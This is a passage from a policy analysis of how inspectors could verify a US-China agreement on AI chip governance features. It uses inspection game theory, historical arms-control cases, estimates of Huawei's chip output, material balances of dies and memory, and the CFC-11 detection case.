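A fixed quota of visits creates another problem, because China can count them and know when none remain. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked on this version of the problem in the early 1960s. Suppose inspectors have one visit to use over two quarters, and getting caught would hurt China as much as success would benefit it. If the visit always comes in the same quarter, China can safely cheat in the other. The inspectors do best by visiting in the first quarter with probability one-third and otherwise saving the visit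 for the second. China can still expect to gain, on average, a third of the benefit of successful cheating, either by cheating immediately, with a one-third chance of getting caught, or by waiting and cheating only if the inspectors have already used their visit.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, combines Dresher's game with Maschler's idea and finds that a binding schedule keeps the other side honest for as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, cheating is free. Under the bargain, a fresh random draw every month would be safer than an annual quota, even though the number of visits would vary from year to year.

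Von Stengel also covers repeated violations whose value changes, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. A hidden stock of chips is similar, because the chip that makes a training cluster big enough may be worth far more than the first. In his model, the best inspection schedule is the same however many violations have succeeded, so inspectors can follow it without knowing how many chips they have missed. This assumes the penalty is proportional to what China stood to gain from the violation.

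### How much China can afford to show

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that money is seldom the obstacle to monitoring. In their account, monitoring that is good enough to detect cheating may also expose so much that the inspected country is no longer safe. Two rich countries that could afford enough visits for a high *p* might therefore still not agree to them.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and another might monitor it. For an agreement to work, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum for *p*, much like the detection threshold. Monitoring also mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. When the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection works, even if both countries would be better off with a deal.

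Suppose China could safely tolerate monitoring with up to a 35 percent chance of detection. If *V* and *L* are both 10, inspectors need a chance above 50 percent, so no agreement is possible. If *L* is 40, they need only 20 percent, and any chance between 20 and 35 percent would work. A heavier penalty can therefore make an agreement possible by reducing how much inspectors need to see.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq appear to be hiding weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. If China refused to let inspectors into a data centre, Washington would similarly struggle to tell whether China was cheating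 or feared how the United States would use what inspectors learned.

Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, because spies could count the ships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period, weapons and type of state, and found the conflict between transparency and security in all of them. Some earlier scholars blamed failed negotiations more on domestic politics.

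Chip inspections fall somewhere between these examples. Advanced fabs are few and large, and their most valuable secrets are mostly commercial. Data centres are more difficult to inspect. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and notes that one cluster may serve ordinary research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military. Someone checking its workload could learn how quickly China can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of short attestations might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and records of power use.

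Better technology could therefore make agreement harder. If American analysts can extract more from the same attestations, both *p* and collateral spying increase, and China may offer less data in response. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the system collects, keeps and discloses. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a state's intelligence services.

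The terms of the agreement can reduce how much monitoring is needed. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden weapon matters less when a hundred are legal. The military exemption discussed earlier could have a similar effect. If the Chinese army already had 50,000 ungoverned chips legally, another 1,000 would add little to what it could do, so *V* would be smaller.

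### After detection

*L* exists only if somebody imposes it. When governments were still debating how to detect nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He put the question "after detection—what?" to readers of *Foreign Affairs* the following year.

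Iklé distinguished between restoring the balance and punishing the violator. Restoration only returns the injured country to the position it would have been in without the agreement. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the terms used here, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. If Washington found 5,000 ungoverned chips and merely insisted that China fit them with the agreed features, China would be no worse off than if it had complied from the start, so it might as well try cheating.

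Punishment deters better but hurts the country that inflicts it. Iklé thought the injured country had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. To punish China under the bargain, Washington would have to give up its access to Chinese fabs and any sales that came with the deal, possibly over a few thousand chips. Iklé expected governments to hesitate because their long-term policies would seem more important than responding to a past violation.

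The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's attack on AI treaties, believes this reluctance is typical of Washington. It claims that American governments avoid calling out violations in order to protect the arms-control process, and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The institute has long been sceptical of arms control, and China's record only partly supports its claim. Washington took no action over the missed Phase One purchases, but it did impose sanctions over missile exports.

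Roberts is less gloomy than Iklé was. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with standing bodies to handle disputes. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who said sanctions were instrumental in bringing North Korea to a nuclear deal in the 1990s. But the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

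If Washington is reluctant to respond and acts on only a fraction *r* of the violations it detects, China cares about *p* times *r*, because it loses nothing when a detected violation draws no response. When *r* is one-half, a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 mean that inspectors must detect more than 40 percent of violations to deter cheating, instead of 20 percent. With a gain and loss of 10 each, even certain detection only makes China indifferent. More inspectors would not help in that case, so the agreement would need a larger or more dependable penalty.

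Governments that suspected China of cheating would often do nothing because the evidence was ambiguous. A satellite can show that a building in Guizhou uses as much power as a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside have working governance features. An intercepted phone call might prove that they don't, but publishing it would prompt China to change its phones. China would also have an innocent explanation ready, which would sometimes be true.

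America would also have to convince other countries, because it could not impose the whole of *L* by itself. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Roberts warns that countries seldom join in punishing a violation that doesn't threaten them, and that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. He also describes how American credibility suffered in the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Asia and failed to persuade many of its own friends.

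### A threshold that gets harder to reach

Detection also has to come while a response can still make a difference, and the time available may shrink. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model covers a pause in AI development, not an agreement about chip features. Two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable, but either might secretly continue.

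In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as the gap closed. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. One that started at month 24 of the pause would need only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hadn't changed.

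Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for an unanswered secret advance and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This threshold stays the same throughout the pause, but the time inspectors have to reach it falls from 12 months to 5.74. Monitoring that gave a 32 percent chance of catching the follower within 12 months would give only about 17 percent within 5.74.

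The inspectors could compensate by monitoring more intensively, but in Gan's model each country will pay for monitoring only up to the amount it gains from cooperating. The cost of the monitoring needed exceeds that gain after month 18.9, when countries can no longer sustain cooperation in the model.

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions and should not be read as a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, or if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, cooperation never starts. If restarting development takes two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. He also counts the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes it, although in the same example the leader still finishes first after the pause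 ends. His monitoring costs cover only resources, not the exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman.

Another version of the model supports Iklé's concern about responses. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the danger from racing, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to respond is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

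These dates don't apply to a bargain over chip features without a pause, because there would be no frozen frontier for China to overtake, but the shrinking window might still apply. If Chinese fabs became more productive, a hidden production line could make enough chips for a training cluster in six months instead of twelve. An inspection schedule that deterred cheating in the bargain's first year could then be too slow to deter it by the third.

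### Three inspections or seven

A *p* just above the threshold makes cheating a bad bet, even though inspectors might still be more likely to miss it than catch it. In Gan's example, a secret advance at the threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if the arithmetic were sound, an American official who told the Senate that inspectors would miss two in three violations would struggle to get the agreement approved.

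Governments had a similar argument about nuclear tests in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from technical experts. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage.

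Technical evidence narrowed the argument over a nuclear test ban. Opponents stressed how well a country might muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that digging the cavity would be difficult and might give the test away. Both sides had real evidence, but they still had to decide how much risk to accept. Critics of a chip agreement could likewise point to any hidden data centre they could imagine, and supporters could reply that the power lines it would need might give it away.

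Dresher's game shows why two governments can't sensibly choose between three and seven inspections a year until they have some idea of what a violation is worth and what will follow if they find one. Suppose that a country has twelve months in which it could cheat once, that an inspection always catches a violation in the same month, and that the penalty equals the gain. With three inspections a year, the country can expect to gain 55 percent of the full prize by cheating. With seven, it can expect 10 percent. If the penalty is four times as large, three inspections reduce that to 22 percent. The example differs from the 1963 problem, in which inspections would have followed suspicious tremors.

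The negotiators never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them without inspectors, but left underground testing legal. A chip agreement could leave a similar gap if it covered the servers that China exports but not the data centres that only inspectors inside China could check.

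## Undeclared fabs and production lines

China would need a hidden supply of chips to fill a hidden data centre. It could build a secret fab, run an undeclared line inside a fab that inspectors know about, or report fewer chips than a declared line makes. A secret fab would leave the most evidence for outsiders to find. Under-reporting would leave very little, because the factory would look normal and only its reported output would be false.

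### A secret fab

The hardest equipment to get would be lithography scanners, which project circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, the only company that sells them, has never delivered one to China. SMIC makes Ascend chips with older "immersion" scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through water, exposing the same layer several times to draw finer lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one immersion scanner capable of this work, ASML's NXT:1980, could still be shipped to China legally.

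A small secret fab might not need many scanners. Suppose each wafer passes through an immersion scanner forty times and one scanner averages 100 wafers an hour, allowing for downtime. That scanner could process about 1,800 wafers a month, enough for several hundred thousand AI chips a year at a modest yield. The fab would also need machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers, and a cleanroom on stable foundations. It would need large supplies of electricity and very pure water, regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and engineers who had run such a process before. Most of those engineers presumably work for SMIC or Huawei already, and their colleagues would notice if a few hundred left.

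Satellites can spot a fab but can't show what it makes, so a secret fab would most likely be a visible plant whose owner says it makes car chips. Analysts already have this kind of trouble with Huawei's suppliers. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, and it works through a growing set of shell companies. Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, refers to dozens of fabs that reportedly produce restricted chips for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes two new plants that are dedicated to Huawei but whose ownership remains unclear. According to American Affairs, unlisted companies and selective leaks have made China's progress harder to assess than ever.

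The same evidence is somewhat encouraging for supporters of an agreement, because analysts outside government found these fabs without any right to inspect them. But Huawei's purchases of foreign equipment helped the analysts find them, and a fab equipped with Chinese machines would be harder to detect.

### A hidden line in a known fab

An extra production line inside a declared fab would share its power supply, water, staff and deliveries. A satellite analyst would see a large fab using slightly more electricity than expected. Inspectors would have to find the line from inside, and they might not have access to the right building. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automatic overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They work as a single factory, but American regulators treat them as two and have put only one on their list of restricted companies.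 If China declared only one of two such buildings, half-finished wafers could move to the undeclared one and either return complete or not return at all.

China might not need a separate line to make undeclared AI chips. SMIC makes phone processors with the same class of process as Ascend AI chips, and phone chips take up much of its advanced capacity, so a manager could schedule AI wafers on a phone-chip line. The AI wafers would use the same machines but different photomasks, the patterned plates that a scanner shines light through. Every chip design needs its own set of dozens of masks. Inspectors would be much more likely to catch this if they listed every mask in the building and checked which ones the scanners had loaded than if they only counted machines.

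### How many chips does China make?

Washington would want its own estimate of Chinese chip output to judge whether a declaration is honest. Published estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 differ widely.

Feith cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents" from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A B300 is a newer Nvidia chip equivalent to about 3.8 H100s. The two figures are separate estimates, not the limits of a margin of error. IFP averages them and adds 50% for other Chinese chip designers, for a national total of 167,000.

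Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, has the newest detailed estimate. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, uses a middle case of one million chips and an aggressive case of two million. The table converts these estimates to H100-equivalents, using IFP's own ratio for IFP's figures and Epoch AI's performance data for the rest.

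| Estimate for Huawei in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | about 200,000–240,000 |
| IFP, late 2025 | – | about 235,000–606,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million or 2 million | about 650,000 or 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

In a forecast that covered imports as well as domestic chips, China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, a quarter of them from Huawei Ascends made in China. Those Ascends would amount to roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, in the lower half of IFP's range. Nvidia's H200 would supply about 60 percent of the total, which now looks too high because Chinese companies have ordered so few H200s.

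Some of the disagreement about Huawei's output comes from whether sources count chips or dies. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned 600,000 of its 910C chips for 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models. Each 910C contains two dies, so a reader who mistakes dies for chips can overstate Huawei's output by a factor of two.

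Yield, the share of dies that work, explains more of the gap than wafer supply does. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, the same defect density leaves 70 percent of phone dies working but only 12 percent of the largest AI dies. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders have to guess them.

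The largest disagreement is over memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM and depend on about two million stacks from CXMT, China's biggest maker of working memory. Those stacks would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI expects a similar number, 240,000, from Chinese HBM, but adds 430,000 chips that use old or smuggled foreign stacks, 80,000 that use newly smuggled ones, and 750,000 of a new model, the 950PR, which it thinks uses no HBM. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's total would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, well inside IFP's range.

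Even the 240,000 may prove too high. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. It is also unclear how many of Huawei's past chips were Chinese-made. TSMC unwittingly made almost three million Ascend dies for Huawei through an intermediary, and McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910 series.

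If China made 1.5 million chips in 2026 but declared only 1.2 million, none of these estimates could prove the declaration false. The missing 300,000 would matter even though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total stock at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. To prove the gap, inspectors would need to see the factory's own records and check them against each other.

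### Counting dies

A material balance is one way to look for undeclared production. It compares what went into a factory with the products, scrap and stock that the factory declares. Nuclear inspectors use the same method to look for missing uranium and plutonium.

A hypothetical fab starts 20,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds 80 dies and 40 percent of them work, so the fab makes 640,000 good dies a month. Its managers divert 5 percent of the wafers, or 1,000 a month, to a secret customer. They declare the remaining 608,000 good dies and claim that all the other dies failed.

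| Each month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Good dies | 640,000 | 608,000 |
| Bad dies | 960,000 | 992,000 |
| Yield | 40% | 38% |

A fab with a true yield of 40 percent could hide 5 percent of its working dies by declaring a yield of 38 percent. That figure would look ordinary, since real yields vary from month to month. A long series of declarations would not help much, because inspectors who have only ever seen 38 percent have no reason to expect 40. A growing fab is even harder to judge. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. At that pace, the hidden 5 percent would equal about two weeks' growth.

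Inspectors could do better by counting the fab's rejected dies. The fab claims 992,000 bad dies but is 80,000 short, with only 912,000, because the bad dies on the diverted wafers left with them. This check works only if the agreement requires the fab to keep its rejects until inspectors have counted them. The managers could still fill the gap with spoiled wafers from equipment tests, so inspectors would need to examine a sample under a microscope. Inspectors could also test some finished wafers on their own equipment to get an independent yield figure.

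Over a year, the diverted wafers yield 384,000 good dies. Each chip uses two dies, so the secret customer gets 192,000 chips, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s if they perform like the 910C. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total 2026 output.

These calculations assume a production line running at a scale that Huawei's memory supply doesn't yet allow. At full output, the line would make 3.8 million chips a year, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for all of Huawei's models. But Patel and colleagues think Huawei could produce enough silicon for it. They estimate that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

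### Counting memory

At eight HBM stacks per chip, the 192,000 secret chips would also need about 1.5 million stacks a year. That is three-quarters of the two million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026, and CXMT could hardly blame such a large loss on bad luck. While HBM is this scarce, inspectors could compare the stacks leaving memory factories with the chips that Huawei declares, and so catch a diversion that they would miss by counting dies.

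The example matches the 910C closely. For a wafer of diameter *d* and dies of area *A*, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI gives the 910C two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds 80 of those. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, which is eight stacks of the 16-gigabyte type that Huawei stockpiled.

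Each wafer yields more working dies for Huawei's newer 950 series. The dies are only about 400 square millimetres, so 143 fit on a wafer, and a larger share of them work because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The defect density that gives a 40 percent yield on the larger die gives about 58 percent on the smaller one. At that yield, the same 1,000 diverted wafers a month would make nearly 500,000 chips a year, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

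The 950DT, the version of the 950 designed for fast memory, has four HBM stacks, so half a million chips would need about two million stacks, which inspectors would also notice. The 950PR is a harder case because it may not use HBM. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own kind of HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the chip with 112 gigabytes of HBM. But Epoch AI concluded from a purported photograph of the chip that the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. It thinks Huawei used something close to LPDDR, the memory used in phones.

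If Epoch AI is right, counting HBM would miss these chips. Counting LPDDR instead wouldn't help much, because half a million 950PRs would use about as much of it as five million phones, and Chinese buyers get more than 250 million phones a year. Using LPDDR to hide the chips would reduce their performance. Patel and colleagues consider such slow memory unsuitable for training leading models with current methods or for running them on a large scale, though Epoch AI thinks the 950PR is a sensible design for the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt.

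A stockpile of old memory could also make the count inaccurate. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, including seven million from Samsung in the month between their announcement and the deadline. If Beijing had held back 12 percent of that stockpile, it could supply all the secret 910Cs in the example for a year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but its estimate depends on assumptions about how much Huawei received and wasted. Samsung's sales records would help inspectors work out how many stacks China bought, and China would then have to account for where they went.

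Some of the memory stacks would have gone into failed products. Epoch AI assumes that one chip in five fails when the packaging plant joins the dies and memory, and every failed 910C wastes eight stacks. A plant could exaggerate its failures to hide chips, just as a fab could understate its yield, so inspectors would have to count the failed packages as well.

### What inspectors could check inside a fab

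Inspectors at a declared fab could first map the building and record the serial number of every scanner. They could also seal any bridge to an undeclared building, keep a list of photomasks and return at short notice. This would make it difficult to run a hidden line there for long. These measures would do nothing against a secret fab unless the agreement also let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Beijing would then have to accept foreign inspectors at a factory that might really make car chips.

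Beijing would have reasons to refuse visits to its fabs even if it was complying. The visits would expose SMIC's commercial secrets, and American officials could use the machines' serial numbers to work out which suppliers had broken export controls. Huawei's purchases through shell companies make that a real worry. An amnesty for equipment already in place might make Beijing more willing to accept visits, though it would be unpopular in Congress.

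Tool tracking would follow chipmaking machines wherever they went. ASML knows where it delivered each lithography scanner and could report every delivery. Scanners need spare parts and skilled maintenance for years, so ASML's engineers could confirm at each service visit that a machine was still in place. A sensor could report if anyone moved it.

The register of scanners would be incomplete from the start. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies rush to buy Japanese and Dutch equipment in the months between a new American rule and any matching rule from those countries. They also say neither country controls re-exports, so a machine can legally reach China through a third country. A single unregistered scanner could supply a small secret fab, so a register that covered 95 percent of scanners would be a poor guarantee against one. Even a complete register would show only how much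 a fab could make, not what it made, because the same scanner can print phone chips and AI chips on the same day.

Production monitoring would close some of that gap by recording what each machine did. A scanner's log can show how many wafers it exposed and which masks it used, and inspectors could compare those totals with the declared output. However, the fab controls the log, so the inspecting side would probably want its own sealed counter beside the wafer track. Chinese engineers would worry about what else the counter recorded. A dishonest fab could also register an AI chip mask as a phone chip mask, so someone would have to examine the masks as well as read their labels.

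Inspectors could also give every die a registered number when the fab first tests it. Any chip later found without a registered number would itself be a violation. Registration would make undeclared chips risky to sell, but it wouldn't reveal a chip that nobody outside the secret programme ever examined.

Every chip must pass through a packaging plant, so inspectors could count chips there. But they might have to watch many more packaging plants than advanced fabs, because packaging is one of China's strengths. Epoch AI names three large Chinese companies with decades of experience, and most of the machines for joining dies together fall outside export controls.

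### When China makes its own tools and memory

Tool tracking and memory counting both work best while China depends on foreign suppliers. ASML, Samsung and their competitors keep records that Washington could ask to see. If Chinese companies supplied the tools and the memory, Beijing would control most of those records.

Scanners will probably be the last foreign tools that China replaces with its own. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) reports that China has partly built EUV prototypes, which are most likely far from fully working. IFP notes that Chinese firms supply none of the market even for immersion scanners. They are reportedly testing an immersion scanner for a much coarser process than the 7-nanometre class that SMIC makes now. ASML took about fifteen years to go from its first commercial immersion scanner to those used for 7-nanometre chips. Epoch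 AI doesn't expect Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030. China could improve faster than ASML did because it knows what works and can take old machines apart, but a register of foreign scanners should stay useful for several years.

China is replacing other foreign chipmaking equipment sooner than scanners. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion. A secret fab could use copied machines for etching and coating but would still need a few smuggled scanners. Inspectors would then have to watch scanners closely, because they could no longer rely on seeing all of the fab's equipment purchases.

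Memory production is changing fastest. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT has so far only sent out samples of its more advanced HBM, and that just 20 to 30 percent of it works. It also reports that a new packaging plant in Shanghai should open by the end of 2026. Huawei already declines to say who makes its HBM.

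Patel and colleagues think CXMT could eventually make tens of millions of stacks a year. If it made 20 million, the 1.5 million stacks for the secret chips would fall from three-quarters of the supply to less than 8 percent, and CXMT could hide them by reporting a yield of 23 percent instead of 25. Inspectors would then face the same problem at the memory factory as at the fab.

An agreement would therefore need its opening inventory early, while foreign records could still be used to detect a false one. If negotiators waited until 2029, the inventory would have to cover several years' worth of chips, scanners and memory that only Beijing had counted.

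### The CFC-11 factories

Outsiders have detected secret production in China before, of the banned gas CFC-11, without inspecting any factories. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developing countries to stop producing the gas by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped in 2007. But small factories in eastern China kept making it, mainly for insulating foam.

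CFC-11 lasts for decades in the air, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly. It fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak the gas, so the team considered whether demolition could explain the rise, but they judged new, unreported production more likely. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the gas was coming from eastern Asia.

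Journalists and campaigners then looked for the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and some of the manufacturers said it worked better.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the location in 2019. They used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind carries pollution from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards from each spike in the readings and calculated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Too few stations were near enough to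 other regions to show where the rest came from.

China had meanwhile inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and tightened its checks on carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11. In 2021 two teams reported that these measures appeared to have worked. Global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to around their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen.

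This is somewhat encouraging evidence about Beijing, because it acted once foreigners had shown that its factories were cheating, and the emissions fell. But it had little to gain by protecting scattered small foam suppliers, and a state chip programme would be worth far more to it. The detection was also late by the standards of a chip agreement. Scientists reported the problem publicly more than five years after emissions began to rise, and in that time an undeclared fab could have supplied chips for several generations of AI models.

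### An outside signal for chips

Foam factories in China that used CFC-11 inevitably released some of it into the atmosphere, where a monitoring station on Jeju, South Korea, could detect it. A finished AI chip emits nothing that such a station could detect, so foreign analysts would need other evidence of undeclared production.

Fabs release fluorine compounds, such as nitrogen trifluoride, which they use to etch wafers and clean their machines. Atmospheric stations can measure some of these gases, but makers of ordinary chips and display screens release them too, and aluminium smelters produce one of the most common. Good filters also destroy most of the gas before it leaves the building. A sudden rise in these gases over one province might prompt a closer look at its factories, but it could not show that one of them was making AI chips. Electricity use could not show this either, because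 a fab for car chips also runs day and night.

When outsiders can get hold of the chips themselves, they can learn more from them without entering a Chinese factory. Epoch AI relies on a teardown of the 910C, in which engineers found TSMC dies and Korean memory in a chip that Huawei was selling as its own.

Buyers could also read the serial numbers. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. If items are numbered from 1 upwards and a random sample of *k* items has *m* as its highest number, a good estimate of the total is

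*m* + *m*/*k* − 1

For August 1942 the statisticians estimated 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342.

Suppose analysts read the serial numbers on 50 Ascend chips and the highest is 1,470,000. They would estimate that about 1.5 million chips had been made, and a declaration of 1.2 million would look too low. Huawei could defeat this method by numbering chips at random, so the agreement would have to require sequential numbers. Huawei could also defeat it by leaving the diverted chips out of the sequence.

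Serial numbers and teardowns would work best against a company cheating for money, because it would have to sell its extra chips, and some would reach people willing to talk or take one apart. The CFC-11 makers were caught partly through their customers. These checks would work less well against a government that put every undeclared chip straight into its own military data centre, because there would be no customers to report or examine the chips.

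## Features disabled or fitted to only some chips

China would not need a secret fab if it could get ungoverned chips from a declared one. With selective deployment, the fab reports every wafer honestly, and its chips differ only in whether the agreed feature is present and switched on. This is much cheaper than undeclared production because the same scanners, memory suppliers and packaging plants serve both kinds of chip. China also doesn't have to smuggle in equipment or explain the absence of a few hundred engineers.

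A material balance wouldn't reveal the missing features either. Suppose Huawei makes and declares 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but leaves the feature off 15,000 of them. The counts of wafers, dies and memory stacks would still match the declared output, because Huawei declared every chip. On Epoch AI's figures, those 15,000 chips would have the computing power of about 8,800 H100s, roughly what OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023.

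Chipmakers routinely switch off parts of a die at final testing, either to sell it as a cheaper model or to work around a defect. Intel On Demand let customers pay to unlock functions already built into their processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions it as a commercial counterpart to chip licensing. A factory that switches off parts of a chip for business reasons could also switch off a governance feature for Beijing, and could pass off the altered chip as a faulty one.

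Disabling the features, or fitting them to only some chips, is riskier than running a secret fab in one way, because inspectors know these chips exist and can ask to see any of them.

### Where a feature can go missing

| Stage | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A second version of the chip lacks the circuit | Extra photomasks, design files and approvals, and a difference in the silicon |
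| Manufacture | The chip has the circuit, but the factory never activates it or gives it a key | Test records, and a chip that can't sign a valid attestation |
| Firmware | The circuit works, but the chip's software doesn't use it | A mismatch with the approved software, for as long as the wrong version is loaded |
| Operation | The feature works, but the data centre keeps inspectors from reaching it | Gaps in the attestations, or attestations that disagree with the chip's electricity use |

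Omissions at the design stage leave the most evidence and involve the most people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in chip manufacturing for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. The interviewee said that, by default, many people in the company would know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because the process requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. The state could order those approvals, but somebody would then have to hide or falsify the records.

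Changing firmware leaves the least evidence, since it doesn't mark the silicon and the approved version may be back in place when inspectors arrive. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware and can't go down. Inspectors could also send queries at random times and require an answer before anyone could reload the approved firmware. Both methods depend on the hardware matching the agreed design.

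### When the maker holds the keys

An American inspector checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre would have help from Nvidia, which designed the chips, knows how their keys work and signs their firmware. To cheat, the Chinese owner would have to tamper with the hardware or find a flaw in it. Ansari thinks even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger from a state is sabotage during design, fabrication or packaging, because it affects a whole production run at once.

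With Ascend chips, China would control all of those stages. It would also control the keys, including the manufacturer's key for signing firmware. The chip treats any firmware signed with that key as genuine, so if Huawei signed firmware designed to deceive, a chip could send a false attestation with a valid signature.

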